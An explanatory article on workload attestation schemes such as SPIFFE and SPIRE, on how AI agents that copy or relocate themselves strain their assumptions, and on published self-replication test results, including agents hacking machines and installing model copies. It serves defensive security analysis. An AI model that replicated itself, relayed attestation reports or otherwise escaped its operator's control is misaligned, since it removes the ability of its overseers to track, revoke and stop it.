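# Workload attestation when an AI agent can copy or relocate itself

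## What it means to give authority to a running program

A workload is a running program, which may be a process, a container (a process packaged with its own files and separated from its neighbours) or a virtual machine. Workload attestation is a way of deciding which workloads may use a computer system's resources. Before a workload receives a credential, other software on the same machine checks properties such as the user account it runs under or the packaged image it came from. If those properties match an entry that an administrator wrote beforehand, the workload receives a name and credential, which together are its workload identity. Other services grant it access based on that identity.

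Engineers designed these schemes for ordinary server software, but some companies now also use them for AI agents. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as give answers. Agents can start further processes and act from other machines, and in tests some have copied a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, to a new host. Anyone who relies on such a scheme therefore needs to determine whether the authority it grants still belongs to one known agent. To do that, they need to know fairly precisely what the scheme checks and what an agent consists of.

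### Why programs need identities

A modern application is usually a collection of smaller programs that call each other over a network. A web page calls a payments service, which calls a database, and each receiving service has to accept or refuse the call. For a long time, services made this decision by network location and treated requests from inside the company's own network as safe. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020), a book by engineers who had built identity systems, describes why this stopped working. Companies moved their software to public clouds, where machines appear and vanish on demand, and some teams went from one deployment every few months to many a day. A network address no longer reliably identified the program behind it, and firewall rules went out of date soon after they were written.

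A seemingly simple alternative is to give each program a password or API key, a fixed string that it sends with every request. These leak easily because developers leave them in source code that ends up in public repositories, or in machine images that other people can extract. To replace a leaked key, an organisation must change it in every service that uses it at the same time, and any service it misses may stop working. It can lock its keys in a central store, but then each program needs a key to open the store, and that key also needs protecting. Feldman and colleagues compare this to the story of a world resting on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on.

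Workload attestation identifies a program without relying on a secret the program already holds. The hardware or the cloud provider confirms the machine's identity, and the machine's operating system reports which program is making the request. Google and Netflix had each built in-house systems for software identity before Joe Beda, a founding engineer of Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), proposed a common version in 2016. His proposal became SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone.

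Many AI agents still run on older kinds of credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products for agents, cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest lend them people's credentials.

### Following one attestation report

With attestation, a service decides whether to accept a program or machine based on evidence about its state, rather than on whether it knows a secret. The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2023. It defines three main roles. The attester is the system being checked, and it produces evidence, a set of claims about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence. The relying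 party is the service that uses the verifier's conclusion to decide whether to accept the attester. The verifier also depends on an endorser, typically the manufacturer, who vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence, and on a reference value provider, often the manufacturer again, who supplies the known-good values to compare against.

In one use case in RFC 9334, a manufacturer sells devices that contain an encrypted machine learning model and wants to release the decryption key only to devices in a good state. The device is the attester, and the manufacturer's key service is the relying party. Suppose the device starts up in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the next piece of software, the bootloader, before running it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of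 the operating system, before starting it. No stage may alter the claims about itself, since a corrupted bootloader could otherwise hide the corruption.

The device sends the signed measurements as evidence. The verifier checks the signature using the manufacturer's endorsement, such as a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device's hardware. It compares the measurements with the reference values under its owner's policy and issues an attestation result. The key service applies its own policy to that result and either releases or withholds the key.

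The attester's evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence directly to the verifier and gets back a result, which it shows to the relying party and may reuse with other relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the result.

The chain of checking ends at a "root of trust", a component that produces no evidence about itself, so somebody has to vouch for it. The verifier's owner accepts a manufacturer's assurance by storing the manufacturer's key. An owner who wants to trust only particular devices can store their keys instead. Birkholz and colleagues note that this is often important, because a person in physical possession of a device can attack it in ways that a distant attacker cannot. They also distinguish trustworthiness,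 which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. An attestation result informs that choice but does not determine it.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

SPIFFE is a standard for naming workloads and for the documents that prove those names. A SPIFFE ID resembles a web address, with a trust domain, such as a company's name, followed by a path such as "billing/payments". Each document, called a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), carries exactly one SPIFFE ID and the signature of the domain's authority. All the workloads in a trust domain can check one another's SVIDs against the same root keys.

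SPIRE is the reference implementation. It consists of a central server that signs the documents and a program on each machine, called an "agent" in SPIRE's documentation. That program has nothing to do with AI. Here, "node agent" refers to that program, and "agent" alone always means the AI agent.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the issuing sequence in some detail. Shortened, it runs as follows:

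1. An administrator registers the workload with the server. The entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with selectors, the properties that a process must show in order to receive that ID. A selector may be a Unix user or group number, a path in the file system, or the Kubernetes service account under which the process runs.
2. The node agent starts up and proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it submits an identity document that Amazon supplies to the machine, and the server confirms the document with Amazon. Elsewhere the proof may be a private key in a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip), or a join token that expires as soon as someone uses it.
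3. The server gives the node agent an SVID of its own and sends it the registration entries that apply to that machine. The node agent then obtains signed SVIDs for those workloads and stores them, before any workload has asked for one.
4. A workload calls the node agent over a local socket, a connection that does not leave the machine. It presents no password or token, and it need not even know its own name.
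5. The node agent gets the caller's process number from the kernel. With that number it looks up the caller's properties, from the kernel and, where containers are in use, from the local Kubernetes software.
6. It compares those properties with the selectors in the entries. On a match it returns the stored SVID. With a certificate come the matching private key and a trust bundle, the set of root certificates for checking other workloads' documents.
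7. The workload presents its SVID to another service, which checks the signature against the trust bundle. With certificates, both ends usually do this at once while they set up an encrypted connection, an arrangement known as mutual TLS.

The documents are short-lived, to limit what anyone can do with a leaked key, and the system replaces them automatically. In Red Hat's demonstration for AI agents, *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), each certificate lasts an hour.

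A SPIFFE ID names a workload, which under SPIFFE's definition may comprise many running instances that all do the same task, such as a web server spread over a cluster of machines. The IETF's draft of a broader architecture for workload identity has moved in the same direction. The 2025 version defined a workload as "a running instance of software" (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025). The current version, *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), treats the workload as a logical entity and the workload instance as one running copy at one point in time. It lets each trust domain choose whether an identifier names the workload or the instance.

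### Two distinctions

Credentials differ in what the presenter has to prove. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A key-bound credential contains a public key and works only if the presenter also proves, usually by signing something, that it can use the matching private key, which stays secret. SPIFFE has both kinds. Its bearer document, specified in *JWT-SVID*, is a signed token containing the workload's name, the intended recipient and an expiry time. Its established key-bound document is an X.509 certificate, the kind that secures ordinary websites, and it authenticates a whole connection. *WIT-SVID* specifies a newer key-bound token, still at the incubating stage, which accompanies a single request. A service must reject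 this token if no proof of the private key comes with it. Because anyone who obtains a bearer token can use it, it typically lasts only seconds to a few minutes, while the key-bound documents last minutes to hours.

The word "attestation" also covers two procedures. Workload attestation, as SPIRE does it, is local. The node agent shares a machine and a kernel with the process it checks, and most of the properties it reads describe how that machine launched the process. The service that later receives the SVID gets a name and a signature, but none of the properties behind them. Remote attestation sends the evidence itself to a distant party. This evidence consists of measurements of the loaded software, with a signature that usually traces back to a key in hardware. Some processors can produce such a report about a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and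 data from the rest of the machine. A deployment can use both procedures. SPIRE accepts a key in a security chip as proof of which machine a node agent is on, but the agent still checks the calling process locally. Salowey and colleagues accordingly cite SPIRE as an example of attestation outside the protocol work that grew from RFC 9334.

### The parts of an AI agent

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun to ask how all this applies to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper, name SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agent workloads. They leave open whether an agent's identity should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and whether it should last for a single task or stay fixed. Part of the difficulty is that an agent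 is an assembly of quite different things:

- The weights. Whoever has this file and suitable hardware can run the model.
- The harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.
- The prompt and memory. These are text: the system prompt that sets the agent's role and limits, sometimes a separate file describing its persona and goals, and whatever the agent has stored from earlier work.
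- The credentials, which let it into other services. Their owner can revoke or replace them, and several agents can share them.
- The process, the harness as it actually runs on some machine at some moment.

An agent's parts can run in different places. In the architecture that Booth and colleagues sketch, the software that fetches tools and data is separate from the reasoning model, and the two exchange messages repeatedly during a task. The model may well run on another company's servers. When such an agent requests an identity from a node agent, the harness is the process connected to the node agent's socket.

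### Four levels of identity

Otsuka and colleagues sort non-human identities into four types, on the ground that confusing them leads people to apply the wrong remedy.

| Level | What it identifies | Typical record or credential | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and their training history | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining |
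| Agent | One configured deployment: system prompt, persona, permitted tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or task |
| Workload | A running process, container or service | SVID | Short-lived |
| Delegated | Permission that comes from a person or organisation | OAuth access token | Set by the grant |

At the model level, two deployments of the same weights have the same identity, even if different instructions make them behave differently. The nearest thing to an identity document at this level is the model card, in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results. Nothing cryptographic connects the card to the model that a given service is running.

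The agent level covers the configuration, any part of which can change while the weights stay the same. An operator can rewrite the system prompt or grant another tool. An attacker can insert instructions into text the agent reads (prompt injection).

SPIFFE and SPIRE work at the workload level, identifying which execution is making a request, on which host and under which cloud account. The same agent configuration may run as thousands of workload instances at once.

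Delegated identity records what somebody has authorised the holder to do. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat different in kind, because a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a delegated grant. The rule is that permissions may only shrink with each handover, so a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a task) cannot end up with powers that the person at the start of the chain never gave.

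Red Hat's demonstration uses three of the levels in a single request. A user named Alice asks an agent called "summarizer-tech" to summarise a document. The program that handles agents' requests opens a connection to the document service and authenticates with its X.509 certificate, which is the workload level. The connection carries a signed token that names summarizer-tech, the agent level, and Alice, the user it acts for. The document service verifies the certificate and the token separately, then consults a policy that lists what each named agent may access. Summarizer-tech gets the document only if both Alice's permissions and that policy allow it. None of these identifiers refers to the model's weights. Red Hat deploys the same container image several times under different names, including "summarizer-hr" and "summarizer-tech", and a newly deployed name has no permissions until someone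 adds them to the policy.

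## What these schemes assume, and the ways an agent can copy or move

A service that accepts an SVID or an attestation report relies on a few checks and assumes the rest. This has mostly been reasonable for ordinary server software. A payments service, for example, does not start helpers, open sessions on other machines or send its own files elsewhere unless a programmer wrote code to do so. An agent may do any of these things during a task. Anyone assessing a scheme should therefore first list its assumptions, then ask which ones no longer hold when the agent copies itself or moves.

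### Two example deployments

Deployment A is a coding agent in a company's Kubernetes cluster. Its harness holds a SPIFFE identity, which it uses to reach the code repository and the build system. The harness also starts sub-agents for parts of a task, and it calls a model that runs on another company's servers.

In Deployment B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and its harness run inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. The machine also has a GPU. The hardware signs a report on the loaded software, and other services release keys and data only after checking that report.

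Both deployments resemble real systems. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE and related standards in production. Omega, the design in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), is close to deployment B. A user sends Omega a random number and receives signed reports on the platform and the GPU. After the agent finishes, another report adds measurements of the models, the agent's policy, the user's input and the result.

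### Seven assumptions

1. The machine and its operating system are honest.
2. A process that matches the selectors is the intended one.
3. Only the workload that received a credential uses it.
4. An attestation report describes the machine that is now making the request.
5. One identity means one instance.
6. The measured software determines what the program will do.
7. Stopping the workload ends its authority.

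The schemes' own documents state some of these openly. Others are assumptions that people tend to add when they rely on the schemes.

Workload attestation by a node agent assumes that the machine has not been compromised, because the agent's information about a process is only as reliable as the local software that supplies it. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020) calls this information "locally-trusted workload attributes" and lists escape from a container among the capabilities an attacker might gain. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used root access (full administrative control) on a Kubernetes machine to get the node agent to issue them the identity of another workload on that machine. They have not seen anyone do this outside a test, and root is already extensive access, but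 they advise organisations to treat root on a machine as access to every identity available there. They recommend hardening the machines, restricting root, prohibiting privileged containers and relying less on selectors that are easy to fake. This advice matters more for a coding agent than for most software, because a coding agent runs commands all day and its container's privileges determine how much those commands can reach.

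Anyone who relies on deployment B must trust the processor's manufacturer and the software inside the virtual machine, but does not have to trust the host's operating system.

Selectors can be strict or loose. In one example, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) describes a service that must run on a machine in a particular Amazon security group, in a particular Kubernetes namespace (a named division of the cluster), under a particular service account and from a particular container image. At the loose end, SPIFFE's identity standard lets an administrator allow any process on a certain set of machines to present a certain identity.

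SPIRE checks only the properties listed in a registration entry. An entry that lists only a namespace and a service account therefore matches any container running under them, including one launched by an agent with permission to start containers. Even Vega's stricter entry does not cover the prompt or the memory. In deployment A, it also does not cover the model at the other end of the network connection.

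**Only the recipient uses the credential.** SPIFFE assumes that workloads are isolated well enough to stop a malicious one from stealing another's credentials after they are issued, but it treats the strength of that isolation as out of scope. Vega explains that a thief can impersonate the workload until the stolen key expires, which takes an hour by default.

That assumption concerns theft from outside, but an agent that rightfully holds a credential may also give it away, perhaps because a document it read contained an instruction to do so, or because sharing seemed useful for the task. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a proposed governance framework for machine identities, describes agents that start sub-agents and pass credentials down the chain, where cryptographic checks on who trusts whom are rare.

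Birkholz and colleagues require a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes, since a verifier might otherwise accept claims that came from a different, more trustworthy environment. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026), an early draft of proposed additions to their architecture, describes two attacks that break this link. In a replay, the attacker presents old evidence from the same machine. In a relay, the attacker forwards the request to a genuine machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. A relay also requires access to what Sardar calls "suitable binding material".

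The usual defence against replay is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the relying party chooses and the attester signs into its evidence. A nonce alone does not stop a relay, because the genuine machine will still sign the new number. Sardar proposes setting up an encrypted connection between the two sides first, then producing evidence bound to that connection. He knows of no attack on this arrangement, though work on a formal proof continues. Even then, the evidence can only describe the recent past, because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a machine's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence.

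**One identity, one instance.** SPIFFE lets many instances share one name, so anyone who takes "coding-agent" in an access log to be a single program is making an assumption that SPIFFE does not guarantee. Otsuka and colleagues observe that anyone can duplicate a container image, a saved model or an API key indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. They conclude that each instance's uniqueness is "unenforceable without hardware binding", meaning without tying a credential to particular hardware.

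The survey argues for this claim but does not test it. It later adds that trusted execution environments can themselves be replicated across machines, and it lists detecting these replicas as a research problem. So by the survey's own account, hardware is necessary but not sufficient. Hardware may not always be necessary, either. An issuer could use ordinary software to keep only one valid credential per name at any time. That would limit the number of credentials, but two copies sharing one credential would still look like a single instance.

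**Measured software and behaviour.** A measurement of an ordinary service is quite informative, because someone who reads the code can list the calls the service can make. Oswal and Cadeddu, who build governance software at Aurite AI, point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) that nobody can draw up such a list for an agent. The model chooses each action and composes its details while it runs. Omega also measures the weights and instructions, which makes the measurement more informative, but the agent keeps reading new text afterwards, and that text can change what it does.

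*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) concludes that identity is not enough once an agent has legitimate access. Its system, AEGIS, monitors agents on shared research computers and checks whether their behaviour still matches the task they are permitted to do. In one of the paper's experiments, several agents carried out an attack together, and AEGIS could detect it only by comparing behaviour across the agents.

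Short-lived credentials make it simple in principle to end an agent's authority. The issuer stops reissuing the credential and the old one expires, which takes minutes in Oswal and Cadeddu's system. But a copied credential remains usable until it expires, and another instance that matches the same selectors will keep receiving new ones.

A workload can also use one credential to obtain others. Otsuka and colleagues describe how a workload can exchange its SVID for a token from Vault, a widely used store for secrets, and then use the token to retrieve passwords or keys. The token and the secrets can remain valid after the SVID expires. Otsuka and colleagues add that services which accept a token typically have no direct channel to its issuer, so they may not learn that the reasons for granting it no longer apply. Oswal and Cadeddu's remedy is a kill switch that their software checks at every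 authorisation, which stops the agent at its next action instead of at the next expiry. This should help wherever requests pass through that software, but a service that accepts the credential directly would not check the switch. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a design in private pilots and give no measured results.

### Five ways to copy or move

**A child process or sub-agent.** A child process is a program that another program starts on the same machine. A "sub-agent" can be a child process, a separate container, or a second conversation with the model inside the same harness. In the last case, the node agent detects only one process and can't distinguish the sub-agent from its parent. Sub-agents are normal in deployment A. The difficulty is that the company approved the parent, but the parent decides what its sub-agents are for.

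**A second instance of the same configuration.** Kubernetes routinely starts extra copies of a service when demand rises. For an agent, it matters more who started the copy and why. Unlike web servers started from the same image, which remain interchangeable, two agents begin to differ as soon as they read different documents and store different notes.

An agent can reproduce itself without copying or moving the model's weights, by copying its harness and still calling a hosted model. The fullest discussion of this case is a March 2026 essay, *Personality Self-Replicators*, which uses OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, as its example. OpenClaw agents differ from one another only in a small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. The rest is free to download. In the essay's harmless illustration, a user asks her agent to put a copy of itself on a rented server, and the agent does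 so with her account while she sleeps. Two agents with the same personality are then running.

Copying an agent's text files and stored history is much easier than copying model weights because the files are far smaller. The essay assumes a generous 1 megabyte for the text and history, compared with 1 terabyte for a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. Over a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the text would take about one second to upload and the weights about nine days.

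However, the copy needs a host, a model provider and eventually money, and each supplier can cut it off. The essay predicts that shutdown will range from simple to very difficult, with the hard cases combining an open-weight model and decentralised hosting that no single company can switch off. Blocking by one model provider only partly works, because the agent can move to another provider or model. The essay is a threat analysis, not an account of an outbreak, and it predicts less harm from such agents than from models that copy their own weights. It credits RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, with describing the case a year earlier.

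Workload attestation handles a change of host more easily than a change of model. A rented server outside the cluster has no enrolled node agent, so the copy cannot obtain an SVID there. The copy's authority is limited to whatever credentials came with the text files, plus access to some model provider. An agent that switches models keeps its persona and memory, but its model-level identity changes completely. A service that approved the agent because of its original model may then be dealing with one it never assessed, even though the agent's name is the same.

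**Acting through another machine while the weights stay in place.** An agent can act through a second machine without being copied, by opening a session or sending a job there. This is often legitimate, as when a coding agent runs its tests on a remote build server. But SPIRE attests processes only on machines that its operator has enrolled. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) identifies this as a general difficulty, because SPIFFE and SPIRE depend on knowing and controlling the infrastructure, while agents work across organisations that do not share it. A relying party may receive a valid credential from a machine it has no evidence about.

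A copy of the model weights can run elsewhere with any harness, and no model provider is involved who could refuse service. But the weights contain no credentials, so someone who copies only the weights gets the model's abilities without the original agent's access.

### Which assumptions each case strains

A dash in the table means that the case adds no particular strain of its own.

| Assumption | Child process or sub-agent | Second instance | Copied harness, hosted model | Actions from another machine | Copied weights |
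|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Honest machine | — | — | Nobody has checked the new host | Nobody has checked the second machine | Whoever runs the new host controls it |
| 2. A matching process is the intended one | It can inherit the parent's user account and container | It matches, whoever started it | — | — | — |
| 3. Only the recipient uses the credential | The parent can pass its credential down | — | Keys and tokens can travel with the text files | A copied token can work from there | — |
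| 4. The report describes the requesting machine | — | Two hosts can produce identical measurements | A relayed report would describe the old host | The report covers one machine and the request comes from another | A relayed report would describe the old host |
| 5. One identity, one instance | Parent and child can share a name | Both instances hold the same name | Two harnesses share a persona and memory | — | The weights have the same hash in both places |
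| 6. Measured software determines behaviour | It may run code that the agent wrote after the measurement | Each instance reads different text | The copy can switch to another model | The measurement leaves out the second machine's software | The new holder can change the harness or retrain the model |
| 7. Stopping the workload ends its authority | A child can outlive its parent | The other instance keeps renewing its credential | Copied tokens work until they expire | Jobs and sessions there can continue | The copy runs on and can seek new access |

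The selector row is nearly empty because SPIRE checks selectors only where a node agent runs. A copy outside the cluster never reaches that check, so it has only the credentials it brings with it, if any. An agent that leaves can therefore escape its operator's control but lose most of its authority. An agent that multiplies inside the cluster may keep all of its authority, because the scheme itself may issue a new, valid identity to a sub-agent or second instance.

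In deployment A, the agent has no weights to copy because the model provider holds them. The most likely cases are sub-agents, extra instances and work on remote machines. A company cannot simply forbid these because they also happen in normal use. In deployment B, the weights are on the same virtual machine as the harness, but the model is public, so a second copy gives away little unless the operator has trained the model further. The valuable assets are the keys and data that other services release after checking the hardware report. A copy on an unapproved machine should fail that check unless it can relay a report from the original.

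## How well AI agents can copy themselves: the test results

Defenders have to decide how capable an agent to plan for. To copy itself in full, an agent has to gain access to another machine, move its harness and weights there, and start the model so that the copy answers requests. Researchers have tested parts of this process since 2023. As far as they know, Air, Volkov and colleagues were the first to have an agent do all of it in one run (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

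Success rates in these tests range from 0% to 100%, largely because the researchers did different amounts of the work beforehand. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the agent started with.

### Tests of separate skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in April 2025. The benchmark divides replication into four areas: obtaining money and computing resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on a new machine, and keeping the copy running there. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one kind of task, the agent has to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers, and in another it has to buy computing time from a cloud provider.

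Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time, did well on 15 of the 20 task families, but the standard was generous: a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The tasks were also separate, so no agent had to complete one stage to begin the next.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The strongest models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing resources, but noticeably weaker at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it.

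An agent that averages 60% on the tests could have a much lower chance of replicating. If replication took four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the agent would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI also notes that its tasks are simplified and that a real attempt would have to go undetected throughout. In 2025, it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

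Some tests involve only the agent's own code, not the model's weights. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models five such tasks inside containers. The agent had to copy its code within a directory, start a new process, leave a process running after its parent had finished, schedule a program to restart regularly, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. The last task required only that the file arrive, not that it run there. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Three models passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed two each.

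SOCK also gives each model an overall score, but this is not much use to a defender, who needs to know whether an agent can copy itself at all, even slowly or wastefully. The score gives so much weight to speed and low resource use that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed every task, came last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with two passes.

### Copying when the researchers supply access

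Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether agents could copy themselves completely, including their weights, but gave them access to the target. They ran 32 open-weight models in the same simple harness. Each agent ran in one container and had to produce a working copy of itself in another, which had its own GPU.

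The agent received an account name and a secret for an authorisation service. The service exchanged these for a bearer token and started a new container for whoever presented that token. The researchers told the agent to replicate itself but not how. They left some necessary software off the list of requirements so the agent would have to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the model and harness were both running in the new container and answered a greeting. Each model had ten trials, with a limit of two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the rest.

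Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a fairly ordinary personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Success rates rose with general ability, correlating at about 0.69 with the models' average scores on a public benchmark.

This experiment is closer to deployment B than to deployment A. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models because a copy of a hosted agent would still depend on the provider's server, which the provider could turn off.

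The authorisation service in the experiment checked only a shared secret, similar to the API keys many agents still use. Workload attestation would have let the service identify the workload making the request. But if that workload had permission to start new containers, the service would still have started one.

### Gaining access, copying and serving in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested an agent without giving it access in advance. They connected two containers on a GPU server. One held the agent and the model files. The other ran a web application with one deliberate weakness and stored login details for the machine where anyone who got into the application could find them.

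The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in, find the login details and install a working copy of the model and harness. The agent had ordinary command-line tools, and its harness approved every command automatically. It had to find the weakness and choose a transfer method on its own. With the open-weight models, one agent broke in and then started a sub-agent to do the copying, so that neither would run out of context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). The Claude and GPT models did the whole job in a single session.

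A run succeeded if the copy answered requests from its new machine. These are the results against the first target:

| Model running the agent | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
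| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models' weights stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers gave those models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could break into a machine and set up another developer's model there.

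Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline rates. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15% and no longer matches Qwen3.6-27B's. The rates that include refusals are better for estimating how often prompts like these would produce a copy, while the headline rates better reflect what a model can do once it tries.

I would not want a security plan to depend on the difference.

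Refusal rates varied widely, even for the same model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second, and 78% against the third. Rewording the request often avoided a refusal, and anyone with a model's weights can train the model not to refuse.

The rates are also for single attempts. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 19% success rate would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and one with a 33% rate would have about an 87% chance. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model may fail repeatedly for the same reason. The samples are fairly small too. The 95% interval, calculated with the method Air and colleagues use for their error bars, runs from about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and from about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4.

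Runs often failed after the agent had already broken into the target. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights in only eight and produced two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs, copied the weights in all 35 and produced 29 working copies. Most of the improvement was therefore in moving large files and setting up software. Qwen3.6-27B failed more often at breaking in, gaining control in 28 of 48 runs, but it copied the weights in 27 of those 28 and produced 16 working copies.

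When a sub-agent failed, it was usually because a transfer timed out or its context filled up. Air and colleagues did not tune the harnesses for this task, and they expect better ones would raise the success rates.

The researchers also tested whether copies could copy themselves, by saving successful copies and running them against new targets. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second step and 6 of 94 at the third.

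The researchers then rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the prompt. The researchers had prepared each target and arranged for the same hostname to point to the next machine each time. One completed chain shows that this can happen but does not establish a success rate.

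### Easy targets

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up made the task easier. Each application had a single weakness that was easy to exploit, and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests protected it. Real web applications rarely expose login details for the underlying machine. The prompt named the target, which had a suitable GPU and enough disk space. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find such a machine, and the researchers think this is probably the main obstacle.

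Later results have weakened the objection about easy targets. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) described a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its designers had planned for likely threats, had the design reviewed for security and did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into the network in all 12 runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

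The conditions also favoured the model. AISI had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra, a closely related model, could consistently discover and exploit serious vulnerabilities but could not succeed against fully hardened targets.

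Zero Energy also tested breaking in, and the model was not asked to copy any weights. It suggests that a frontier model without safeguards could complete the first part of the Palisade experiment, the break-in, without a planted weakness. The Palisade results are still the better evidence for the later steps.

The GPT models are closed, so they could at most install another model on the machines they reach. An agent that copies its own weights will normally use an open-weight model, and those are somewhat less capable. In its 2025 report, AISI cited estimates that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. If the gap is still about that size, defenders have only months before open-weight models can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did.

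### Large files and scarce GPUs

Several security experts are not convinced that the Palisade result is an immediate threat. Their main objection, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is that moving files of hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, argues that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He is more worried about human attackers than about rogue AI systems.

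The Palisade paper gives some reasons why a company might not notice an agent copying itself. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, and companies that work with machine learning routinely transfer files of this size, so one more transfer may not stand out. The smaller models need less space and run on a single GPU. The agents also used several transfer methods, and some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, instead of copying them from the original machine. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, cited by Air and colleagues.

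The experts' objection therefore helps defenders more on some networks than on others. A 100-gigabyte transfer should stand out in a cluster that only runs web services, if someone is monitoring, but it may look normal in one that loads models every day. Watkins's argument is stronger for the largest models, but the models that copied themselves in these tests were much smaller.

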